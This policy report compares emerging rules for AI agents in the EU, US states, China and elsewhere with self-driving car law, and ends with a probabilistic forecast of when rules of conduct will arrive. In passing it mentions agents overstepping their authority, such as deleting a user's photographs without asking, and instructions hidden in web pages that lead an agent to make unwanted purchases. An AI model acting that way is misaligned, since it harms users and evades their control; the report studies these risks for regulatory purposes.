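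Classifying a general-purpose agent by intended use is awkward because its provider may intend it for almost anything. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to three assumptions behind the act: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a clear role. An agent that picks up new tools and carries out long tasks strains all three assumptions. One company may make the model, another build the agent and a third use it, and each knows things that the others need.

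The vending machine best illustrates Gardhouse and colleagues' complaint about performance. The act judges high-risk systems by accuracy, consistency and robustness. Accuracy suits a system that gives one answer to one question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, but Claude's losses built up over a month of sales and did not come from a single wrong answer. They think robustness comes closest to what matters, but is hard to achieve in practice.

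Gardhouse and colleagues find that the act deals poorly with the privacy problems of agents that move between private and professional settings. For example, a person who lets an agent read their email may want it to use a hospital letter to book a taxi but not to fill in a form for their employer. The act's human oversight duties depend on somebody watching the agent, but agents are meant to work without being watched. Gardhouse and colleagues also find gaps on fairness, both in the decisions agents make and in who benefits from good ones.

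The rules are tighter for providers of the general-purpose models that agents run on, especially models that present systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these extra duties. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the act contains little on malicious misuse of agents, whereas the code requires extensive measures on misuse and cybersecurity. Companies had a large part in shaping the code and have much discretion in applying it. Enforcement is split between national market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and if an agent is built in one country on a model from another, each could wait for the other to act.

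The argument for new rules on conduct is strong on classification, because the act's most demanding duties can miss an agent that does real harm outside the eight areas. It is weaker on performance, because a business whose own agent sells cubes at a loss can switch it off, and ordinary commercial pressure should correct much of the poor performance. The harder cases are consumers who can't tell that an agent is choosing badly for them, and strangers who never agreed to deal with one.

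### Duties that moved or shrank

The high-risk duties would have begun to apply in August 2026. About five weeks before then, on 29 June, the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment that postponed them. Duties for systems in the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. Germany had the same problem with Level 3 cars after 2017, but instead of being postponed, its statute stayed in force and could not be used.

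Colorado retreated further. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, with duties for companies that develop or use high-risk systems. Industry called the duties vague and burdensome, and even supporters agreed the statute needed work. Legislators failed to agree on a fix in 2025, so they delayed its start until June 2026. With two weeks left in the 2026 session, the act's sponsor introduced a full rewrite, SB 189.

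According to MultiState, the rewrite as introduced would drop the requirements for companies that use such systems to assess their impact and run a risk management programme. It would also remove the act's "algorithmic discrimination" standard and leave bias to existing anti-discrimination law. The remaining duties would mostly concern disclosure. Developers would describe their training data and their systems' limitations, and companies using the systems would tell consumers when automated technology contributed to an important decision. The rewrite came before the 2024 act had applied to anyone. MultiState links the wider slowdown in state legislation to pressure from the White House and legal challenges, and notes that Connecticut also scaled back its plans.

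Neither version was written specifically for agents. An agent that evaluates job candidates could fall under either, because it influences an important decision about a person, while one that orders groceries would normally fall outside both. The reversals therefore removed or delayed duties on makers. They did not repeal a rule of conduct for agents, because there was none.

### China's three kinds of decision

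Chinese regulators have gone furthest in writing down what an agent may decide. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. They define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

Item 6 of the opinions, in the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divides decisions into

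- those that only the user may make,
- those that the agent may make if the user authorises it, and
- those that the agent may make by itself.

Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them. Agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

The agencies did not assign any decisions to these groups. Geopolitechs lists some that still need to be assigned: whether an agent may order goods, make payments, delete files, email customers, submit government forms or approve loans. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would instead let each consumer choose how many of an agent's contracts to confirm. Under the Chinese scheme, the state could reserve some decisions for people even if they would rather delegate them.

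"Beyond what the user has authorised" will be as hard to test as a "sufficient distance". If a user tells an agent to book a cheap flight to Rome on Friday, it is unclear whether that authorises a ticket with no refund, two changes of plane or a fee for a suitcase. An inspector could check whether the agent followed a budget, a list of permitted sellers or a rule against non-refundable purchases, but would have to decide what price counts as cheap before checking whether the flight was.

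Other items more closely resemble the vehicle rules. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may work, and may use filing requirements, tests and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, companies assess themselves, report information and rely on the rules of platforms and industry bodies. If regulators introduce filing and testing before use, these requirements would be the closest thing to a permit for agents anywhere.

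### Are the Chinese opinions law?

Accounts differ on the document's legal force. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) uses "guidelines", while Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) uses "rules", "guidelines" and "policy framework" within a few lines.

The opinions are a policy document, not a statute or a formal ministry regulation, and notices of this rank generally cannot create permits or penalties. The text fits this reading. In item 5 the agencies promise to speed up research into policies and regulations on agents, which they would hardly need to do if the opinions were the regulation. Under item 11, filing, tests and recalls are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards.

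In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes the opinions as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 and create a good policy environment. That plan aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. The opinions list 19 settings in which to use agents, and they devote at least as much space to promoting agents as to restraining them.

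According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, regards the opinions as a supporting document to the AI+ plan, aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, with legislation to follow. The word "rules" is therefore partly accurate, because a city government or state hospital will treat the opinions as instructions. A private developer cannot be fined merely for ignoring them, but may find it harder to sell to such a hospital.

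So they count as soft law here, though a government backs them. China's firmest recent action on agents concerned ownership. In April the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

### Chinese standards, voluntary and mandatory

Binding rules on agents are more likely to arrive through a standard, as they did for Level 3 cars. On 27 June 2026 China's standards administration (国家标准委, 2026) approved a project for a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. The project is listed first in a batch of 29 and has eighteen months, the longest schedule in the batch. The drafters include China Mobile and the national centre that handles computer emergencies. The administration ordered an English version only for this standard, perhaps because the opinions call for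 China to take part in writing international standards.

The planned standard's title mentions security, which could mean duties on makers to test and protect their software, limits on what the agent itself may do, or both. No text specifies which yet.

A draft guide published on 29 July gives some indication of the content. It covers agents that deal with other agents and with outside tools, and MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists identity authentication and access control among its safeguards. These address the question that Amazon and Perplexity fought over, though in a different form, since an agent would have to prove which agent it is before another system let it in. The public has two weeks to comment, until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026).

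The guide has "requirements" in its title, but they are only recommendations. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) interprets the guide as echoing the mandatory project, and predicts that a mandatory standard would extend Chinese AI rules from content and training data to systems that act. Separate security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents had appeared on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). They are also soft law.

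On 22 May the authorities issued eight lower-ranking technical documents on how agents connect. They are marked GB/Z, which denotes guidance and is weaker than GB/T, the mark of a recommended standard. 马 reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that more than thirty organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, helped write them. They cover identity codes for agents, how agents describe themselves and find one another, and how they call on tools. Companies don't have to follow them, but once many products use the same identity code, a later rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be much easier to write and test.

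### Guidance in other countries

American agencies have started on the same technical questions with even less compulsion. In February 2026 the national standards institute, NIST (2026), launched an initiative on agent standards. It asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned to follow these with listening sessions on what keeps particular sectors from adopting agents. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies have advised organisations to log what agents do, keep people in charge and give each agent only the access its task needs, so that an agent that books meetings, for example, could use the calendar but not the payroll system.

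Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, four months before the Chinese opinions. Neither document is binding on companies. The University of Hong Kong's note *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes Singapore's approach as bottom-up and China's, with its list of priority settings, as typically top-down.

Japan's 2025 AI act mainly promotes research and use, and has no penalties for companies. In Britain, the Law Commission, whose review led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The Commission raised the question of who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, but proposed no reform. The countries with the most complete statutes for driverless cars therefore have few rules specific to AI agents, apart from the EU rules that apply in Germany.

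### The kind of rule that is missing

The table sorts the main items by force and by the four kinds of rule. Some fit more than one kind.

| Item | Force in December 2026 | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth Circuit ruling on Perplexity (US) | court ruling, early stage of the case | permission, in effect; bears on liability |
| Bar on the "autonomous AI" defence (California) | statute in force | liability |
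| Telling people they are dealing with AI (EU) | in force since August 2026 | conduct, on one point |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models (EU) | in force | maker's duty |
| High-risk duties (EU) | postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | maker's duty |
| Colorado's 2024 act | delayed to June 2026; narrower rewrite introduced that spring | duties on makers and users |
| Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act (EU) | proposal | permission and conduct |
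| Implementation Opinions (China) | policy document | conduct, in outline; maker's duties |
| Security standard for agents (China) | project approved, no text | probably maker's duty, perhaps conduct |
| Agent security guides (China, US) and Singapore's framework | soft law | mostly duties on makers and users |

No binding rule of conduct yet covers what an agent does with its user's money, accounts and files. The nearest rule, the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, covers only disclosure, so an agent can comply with it and still buy the wrong thing. There is no permit system for agents either, and developers have released them without one.

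Duties on makers and liability rules don't substitute very well for rules of conduct for the agents themselves. Suppose a German user asks an agent to tidy up a cloud account, and it deletes ten years of photographs. The agent had disclosed that it was AI, its use was not high-risk, and the provider may have tested it properly. The user might recover some money under contract or product liability law if the photographs have a monetary value and the user can show a defect or a breach, but no rule in force required the agent to ask before deleting.

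The Digital Fairness Act would not change that case, because its article on agents covers software that concludes contracts, and deleting a file does not conclude one. China's mandatory standard is more likely to. The Cyberspace Administration, which is in charge of the standard, explained the opinions in May and named unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour among the risks that had prompted them.

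## What the vehicle record predicts for general-purpose AI agents

Hardly any binding rules of conduct for AI agents exist yet, so a forecast of when they will arrive has to borrow its durations from another machine. The argument for borrowing them from self-driving cars has three premises:

1. Self-driving cars are autonomous machines that public law governs.
2. Their law followed a course that one can measure.
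3. AI agents resemble self-driving cars in the respects that set the pace.

If all three hold, rules for agents should come in a similar order and after similar delays.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of cars, but its equivalent is only partly true of agents. The police can act against a car that runs a red light even if nobody complains. If an agent overpays for a washing machine, usually only its user has a claim, under contract law. Public law matters more when the agent breaks into an account or misleads a consumer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder who uses a team of agents instead of employees and lets them run the company unsupervised. The agents' actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

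The second premise holds for the later stages. Once a government had a bill, the median wait for a statute was six months, and the median wait from statute to usable rules was 22 months. The wait before the bill is much less certain, because the same five countries give a median of 5.5 or 13.6 years to a law on driverless cars, depending on the starting date used. Lags for other technologies vary even more. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, found almost no research on how long regulation takes to follow an invention. It roughly estimated lags of more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about thirty for hacking.

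The third premise is the most doubtful, because agents lack three conditions that held for vehicles. Old law required a driver, so carmakers needed new law. Legislators also had a traffic code to refer to, and approval authorities already existed.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* against generalising from vehicles at all. They write that regulation of AI systems that control physical processes tends to consist of testing and certification before use, and that such rules are too specific to the activity to support general conclusions. An agent, by contrast, is a general-purpose technology that companies customise for each application. Its user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and may recruit other AI systems to help.

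Test engineers know roughly what a car will have to do, because every trip consists of driving, but an agent's tasks are harder to predict. An agent asked to cut a household's bills might switch electricity supplier, cancel an insurance policy or write to the landlord. Reed and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can drift with use, so an agent certified in January might behave rather differently by June.

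This is a good argument against copying the content of vehicle rules, such as type approval and following distances, but a weaker one against using their timing to forecast agent rules. Governments spent most of the time it took to write vehicle rules deciding what they wanted, consulting, and waiting for other bodies, none of which is specific to driving. Reed and colleagues also make the point in a single paragraph, with only the British act as an example, and do not test it against the record. But if legislators have to invent the content of agent rules, the wait before the first bill could well be longer than it was for vehicles.

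### Reasons to expect slower rules

Agents have no equivalent of the traffic code. A legislator can require cars to obey traffic law in one sentence because that law is in one place and covers most of what a car does. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, names the Computer Misuse Act and the Fraud Act among dozens of statutes that an agent's actions could involve. It recommends general principles on criminal liability for what agents do, rather than amending each statute separately. That would be quicker, but it would settle only who is guilty, leaving open how an agent should behave.

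Applying human law to AI agents would also leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI systems. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around the safeguards that stop human traders from manipulating markets. Such cases would need new rules, the kind that took longest to write for vehicles.

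Agents also have no single regulator. Reed and colleagues examine British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, and one agent could fall under all three. When several companies share the work, it is also unclear which one is responsible. The company that trains the model knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the business that uses it has the opposite problem. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the supply chain has complete information. Carmakers have suppliers too, but one company can vouch for the finished car.

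AI agents do not operate within a bounded area. A German authority can approve a driverless shuttle for certain streets, and California can keep Waymo off its freeways. These powers let officials permit a machine before they have solved every problem with it. The nearest equivalents for an agent are a list of permitted websites or a spending limit, but its provider or user sets these, and a general-purpose agent needs wide access to be useful.

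Cars can also stop. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares how people interact with cars and with agents, observes that current self-driving cars are designed to be defensive. Legislators relied on this design when they required a safe stop. An agent, however, may leave its user worse off by stopping than by carrying on, for example if it has cancelled one flight but not yet booked the next.

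### Reasons to expect faster rules

Legislators are paying attention to AI agents much earlier than they did to self-driving cars. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to paying subscribers in January 2025, and about a year and a half later Senator Mark Warner had a bill on consumer agents. The first House bill on self-driving cars came almost seven years after Google announced its self-driving car project.

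Warner's AI AGENT Act comes close to setting rules of conduct. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an agent would need a user's documented, revocable authorisation, limited in scope, to act and would have to record its actions. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first.

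Other bills followed the Hugging Face incident in July. A House bill that month would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes September's Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give the standards institute NIST a year to write security standards for organisations that use agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

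The number of bills is a poor predictor of the number of laws. Sabin reports that AI bills had gained little traction in that Congress, and vehicle bills have done no better since 2017. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Democrats have since won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Donald Trump can veto bills until January 2029. He called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, then signed a voluntary accord with AI companies.

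The most ambitious new bills also regulate companies more than agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, close to the 22-month median for vehicle rules.

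Agents also spread faster than cars because a software company can release one in many countries on the same day, whereas a robotaxi company has to enter one city at a time. More people will therefore run into problems sooner. However, accidents did not reliably speed up vehicle law. No statute followed soon after the Uber crash. California acted quickly against Cruise in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and against Waymo in November 2026, six days after its cars entered a closed section of freeway. Both times, the state used existing powers. Incidents with agents may likewise lead to quick enforcement of existing law while new laws still take a long time.

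Legislators have vehicle statutes to copy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, adapts Britain's approach to vehicles for AI agents and proposes five levels of autonomy. At Levels 1 and 2, where users closely supervise narrow tasks, they would remain mostly liable. Responsibility would begin to shift to developers at Levels 3 and 4, and they would bear more of it at Level 5.

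Interface acknowledges that if less control always meant less liability, users might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents and expect someone else to pay. It also notes that British users of self-driving cars will know that an authority has approved the vehicle, while agents have no such approval. The brief would help a legislature write a liability rule quickly, but it gives much less guidance on what an agent may do.

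### Whether existing law is enough

Some scholars expect few new rules because they think few are needed. The Regulatory Review summarises an article by Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, who argues that tort law, the law on compensation for harm, needs only targeted refinements. For example, courts could treat substandard training data like a manufacturing defect. Medical malpractice cases already deal with similar problems of proving what caused an injury. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology would rely more on engineering. They argue that the software connecting an agent to its developer constrains the agent, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents.

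Agency law, the most obvious existing law for AI agents, may not apply to them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that a program cannot legally be an agent at common law, although some scholars would extend the doctrine as programs become more autonomous. Consumer law also fits badly. Christoph Busch of the University of Osnabrück points out that EU disclosure rules assume a person evaluates the information, an assumption that fails when software does the buying. Instructions hidden in a web page could also make an agent buy something its user never wanted.

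Suppose a developer sets up a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. The user never sees this setting and may never know there was anything to complain about. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Herbosch's argument is persuasive on compensation, its main subject, but it does not help much with a harm that the victim cannot detect, which the conflict-of-interest rule in the Digital Fairness Act addresses.

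Some legislatures may never write rules for agents, just as Congress may never pass a vehicle act. The vehicle record also suggests that new liability rules are less likely than new rules of conduct.

### Legal duties for the agent itself

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and several co-authors propose that AI agents used in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains a legal difficulty with this proposal. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law.

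One way out is a fiction, in which an agent has broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This requires no new legal category. The institute's essay prefers to impose real duties on agents without giving them any rights, for three main reasons:

- Agents may soon do things no human could, such as copying themselves or talking to hundreds of people at once, and a court could not sensibly ask whether a human would have broken the law by doing the same.
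- A law written only for AI agents is one that no human could break, so the fiction would not work for it.
- Employers are liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one, so extending that rule to agents requires agents to have duties.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis, explains how the law-following AI proposal builds on orthodox agency law, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. That duty stops the people who hire them from profiting by delegating the harmful part of the work.

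O'Keefe and his co-authors expect agents to read laws in ordinary language. If they are right, their proposal could also shorten the slowest part of the work, because developers would not have to translate each rule into code, as engineers had to with "sufficient distance". But an authority would still need a way to check that the agent had interpreted the law correctly.

Penalties are also a practical difficulty, because a program has no money or licence to lose and any sanction has to fall on a company. Vehicle law does much the same without a new legal category. Regulation 157 requires the system to comply with traffic rules, and the approval authority enforces this against the manufacturer. A legislature could similarly require that any agent on sale be capable of obeying the law that would apply to a person doing its task, which would be the easiest rule of conduct to pass but the hardest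 to test.

### Mallinson's case for the states

In their 2023 article, Mallinson and colleagues argue that American AI policy will develop largely through the states, as vehicle policy did. With Congress deadlocked, states act instead, learning from one another and competing for companies. The federal government may then adopt the state policies that succeed, but this is slow and not guaranteed.

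The result is a patchwork of state rules, and companies must pay both to find out what each state requires and to comply. They also gain leverage, because they can settle where the rules suit them and press other states to follow. Mallinson and colleagues warn that new rules are layered on old ones written without the machine in mind. Most states, for example, require a licence to operate the laser sensors that surveyors use to locate objects precisely, and in principle a state could use that law against self-driving cars. A state might likewise try to apply its licensing law for travel agents to software that books holidays.

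The prediction has held up well so far. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, found that nearly every state with a 2026 legislative session introduced AI bills. California enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas, and Illinois passed a requirement for independent audits of certain large AI developers. CCIA lobbies for a single national approach, so it has a reason to stress fragmentation, but the bills exist. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, judges that the election has upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

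Vehicles are still an imperfect guide. The article describes one technology at one date and mainly proposes a research agenda, so it does not test whether other kinds of AI follow the same path. Unlike a car, an agent can also operate in several states at once. It may serve a user in Ohio from a server in Oregon and buy from a shop in Texas, so one large state's law could affect agents across the country. This makes the first state law more important than it was for cars and gives companies a stronger reason to ask Congress to override it.

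### A worked forecast

The following calculation is original to this report and uses the dates measured earlier. A rule counts if it is binding, in force, and written for AI agents or the models they run on. A rule of conduct must also cover what an agent does with money, accounts or files, so the existing EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI does not count as one.

The forecast for agents counts from the release of Operator in January 2025. That release resembles the start of Waymo's first paid service in December 2018, because customers could buy the product. But governments had already had eight years to think about self-driving cars by 2018, so it may be closer to Google's announcement in October 2010. Adding the median delay from each vehicle event to a vehicle law gives a typical country a law on agents in July 2030 if Waymo's service is the better comparison, and in August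 2038 if Google's announcement is.

To get probabilities, one can convert each clock into a yearly rate. Three of the five countries passed a law allowing driverless cars. Counting each country's years until it legislated, or until today if it has not, gives:

3 / (2.6 + 3.4 + 5.5 + 8.0 + 8.0) = 0.109 per year, from 2018

3 / (10.8 + 11.5 + 13.6 + 16.2 + 16.2) = 0.044 per year, from 2010

The next step is to adjust for the differences between cars and agents. The multipliers are judgements:

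| Difference from vehicles | Multiplier |
| --- | --- |
| No code of conduct to import | 0.7 |
| No approval authority, and no company that needs permission | 0.7 |
| More bills, more incidents and more concerned voters | 1.5 |
| EU and Chinese texts to copy | 1.3 |

Their product is 0.96, so they almost cancel out, and the rates become 0.104 and 0.042. The 22 months between a statute and usable rules then have to come off the available time. For a rule to be in force by the end of 2036, a country has about 8.2 years to pass its statute. With a constant yearly rate r over t years, the chance is

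1 − e^(−r × t)

which gives 57% at the higher rate and 29% at the lower one. This is the estimate for Britain and Japan, neither of which has a bill on agents. Britain may take longer than 22 months to write the detail and Japan less, but that changes the 2036 figures by only a few points.

The EU has proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which includes an article on agents. The act's rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. If it takes 40 months from proposal to entry into force, as the AI Act did, the article would apply from March 2031. If it takes as long as the EU's trading rules did, the article would apply from February 2033. The table is based on a 75–90% chance that the article survives in recognisable form and, if it does, a 60–80% chance that it applies by the end of 2031. The same figures apply to Germany, which is bound by EU rules. The act does not cover agents that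 operate computer systems without concluding a contract. Nobody has proposed EU rules for those, so the table uses the same estimate for them as for Britain.

China's mandatory security standard is scheduled to take 18 months from June 2026. If it takes effect a year after publication, as the vehicle standard will, it will apply from December 2028 at the earliest. The table gives the standard a 20–40% chance of keeping to that schedule and a 60–80% chance of limiting what agents do, rather than only how companies build them.

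Congress has not passed a vehicle law in any of the five two-year terms since 2017. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few trials, the chance for the next term is (0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 14%. The table uses a range of half to one and a half times that figure, or 7% to 21%.

Over about twelve years, 18 of the 50 states authorised tests of autonomous vehicles, a rate of 3% per state per year. Rules of conduct are harder to write, so the table uses 0.5–1.5% per state per year to estimate the chance that at least one state will have such a rule. States copy one another, so this estimate is less certain than the calculation implies.

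The results, rounded to about five points, are the chances that a rule of conduct for agents is in force by the end of each year:

| Jurisdiction | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU and Germany: agents that conclude contracts | under 5% | 45–70% | 75–90% |
| EU and Germany: agents that operate computer systems | under 5% | 15–30% | 30–55% |
| China | 10–30% | 55–75% | 80–95% |
| United Kingdom | under 5% | 15–30% | 30–55% |
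| Japan | under 5% | 15–30% | 30–55% |
| United States, federal | under 5% | 10–30% | 25–65% |
| At least one US state | 30–70% | 70–95% | 90–99% |

The other three kinds of rule need further assumptions, so their figures are rougher. Permission rules get half the conduct rate, because agents are already legal and companies have no reason to ask for permission. Liability rules also get half, because courts can manage without them, though these rules do not have to wait for technical detail. Duties on makers get one and a half times the conduct rate in Britain and Japan, and up to twice the 14% figure in Congress, where the strongest bills impose such duties. The EU's permission rule is in the same article as its rule of conduct. China's permission figures are a judgement based on its plans for filing and testing in sensitive sectors. Each cell gives the percentage chances by the end of 2028,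 2031 and 2036.

| Jurisdiction | Permission | Liability | Maker's duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU and Germany | under 5; 45–70; 75–90 | 5–10; 10–25; 20–40 | in force |
| China | 10–25; 35–60; 55–80 | 5–10; 10–25; 20–40 | 20–40; 90–95; over 95 |
| United Kingdom | under 5; 5–15; 15–35 | 5–10; 10–25; 20–40 | under 5; 20–40; 40–70 |
| Japan | under 5; 5–15; 15–35 | 5–10; 10–25; 20–40 | under 5; 20–40; 40–70 |
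| United States, federal | under 5; 5–15; 15–35 | 5–10; 10–25; 20–40 | 5–10; 25–45; 50–75 |
| At least one US state | 15–45; 45–80; 70–95 | in force (California) | enacted (Illinois) |

### What moves the forecast most

For countries without a bill, the choice of start date affects the forecast most. Treating January 2025 as the equivalent of 2010 instead of 2018 lowers Britain's chance of a rule of conduct by 2036 from 57% to 29%. The 57% would fall to 43% without the multiplier for political attention, or to 49% if the detailed rules took 43 months, as they did for Germany's Level 3 act.

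For Germany, the start date hardly matters because the EU has already made a proposal. The German forecast depends mainly on whether Parliament and Council keep the article on agents. If the chance that they would keep it were only 50%, the chance of a rule on contracts by the end of 2031 would fall to 30–40%.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although no country in the vehicle record passed a driverless law in the first ten years after Google's announcement. It does not allow for a disaster either. A fault in a widely used agent could affect all its users on the same day. No car crash has stopped thousands of vehicles at once, so the vehicle record does not show how fast a legislature would respond.

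The 2018 date looks like the better match where bills on agents already exist, as in the United States, because legislators there have moved past the stage cars were at in 2010. The better match is harder to judge for Britain and Japan. Their governments can see the same products and incidents, but neither has decided whether it wants a law on agents, and for vehicles that decision took longer than everything that came after it.
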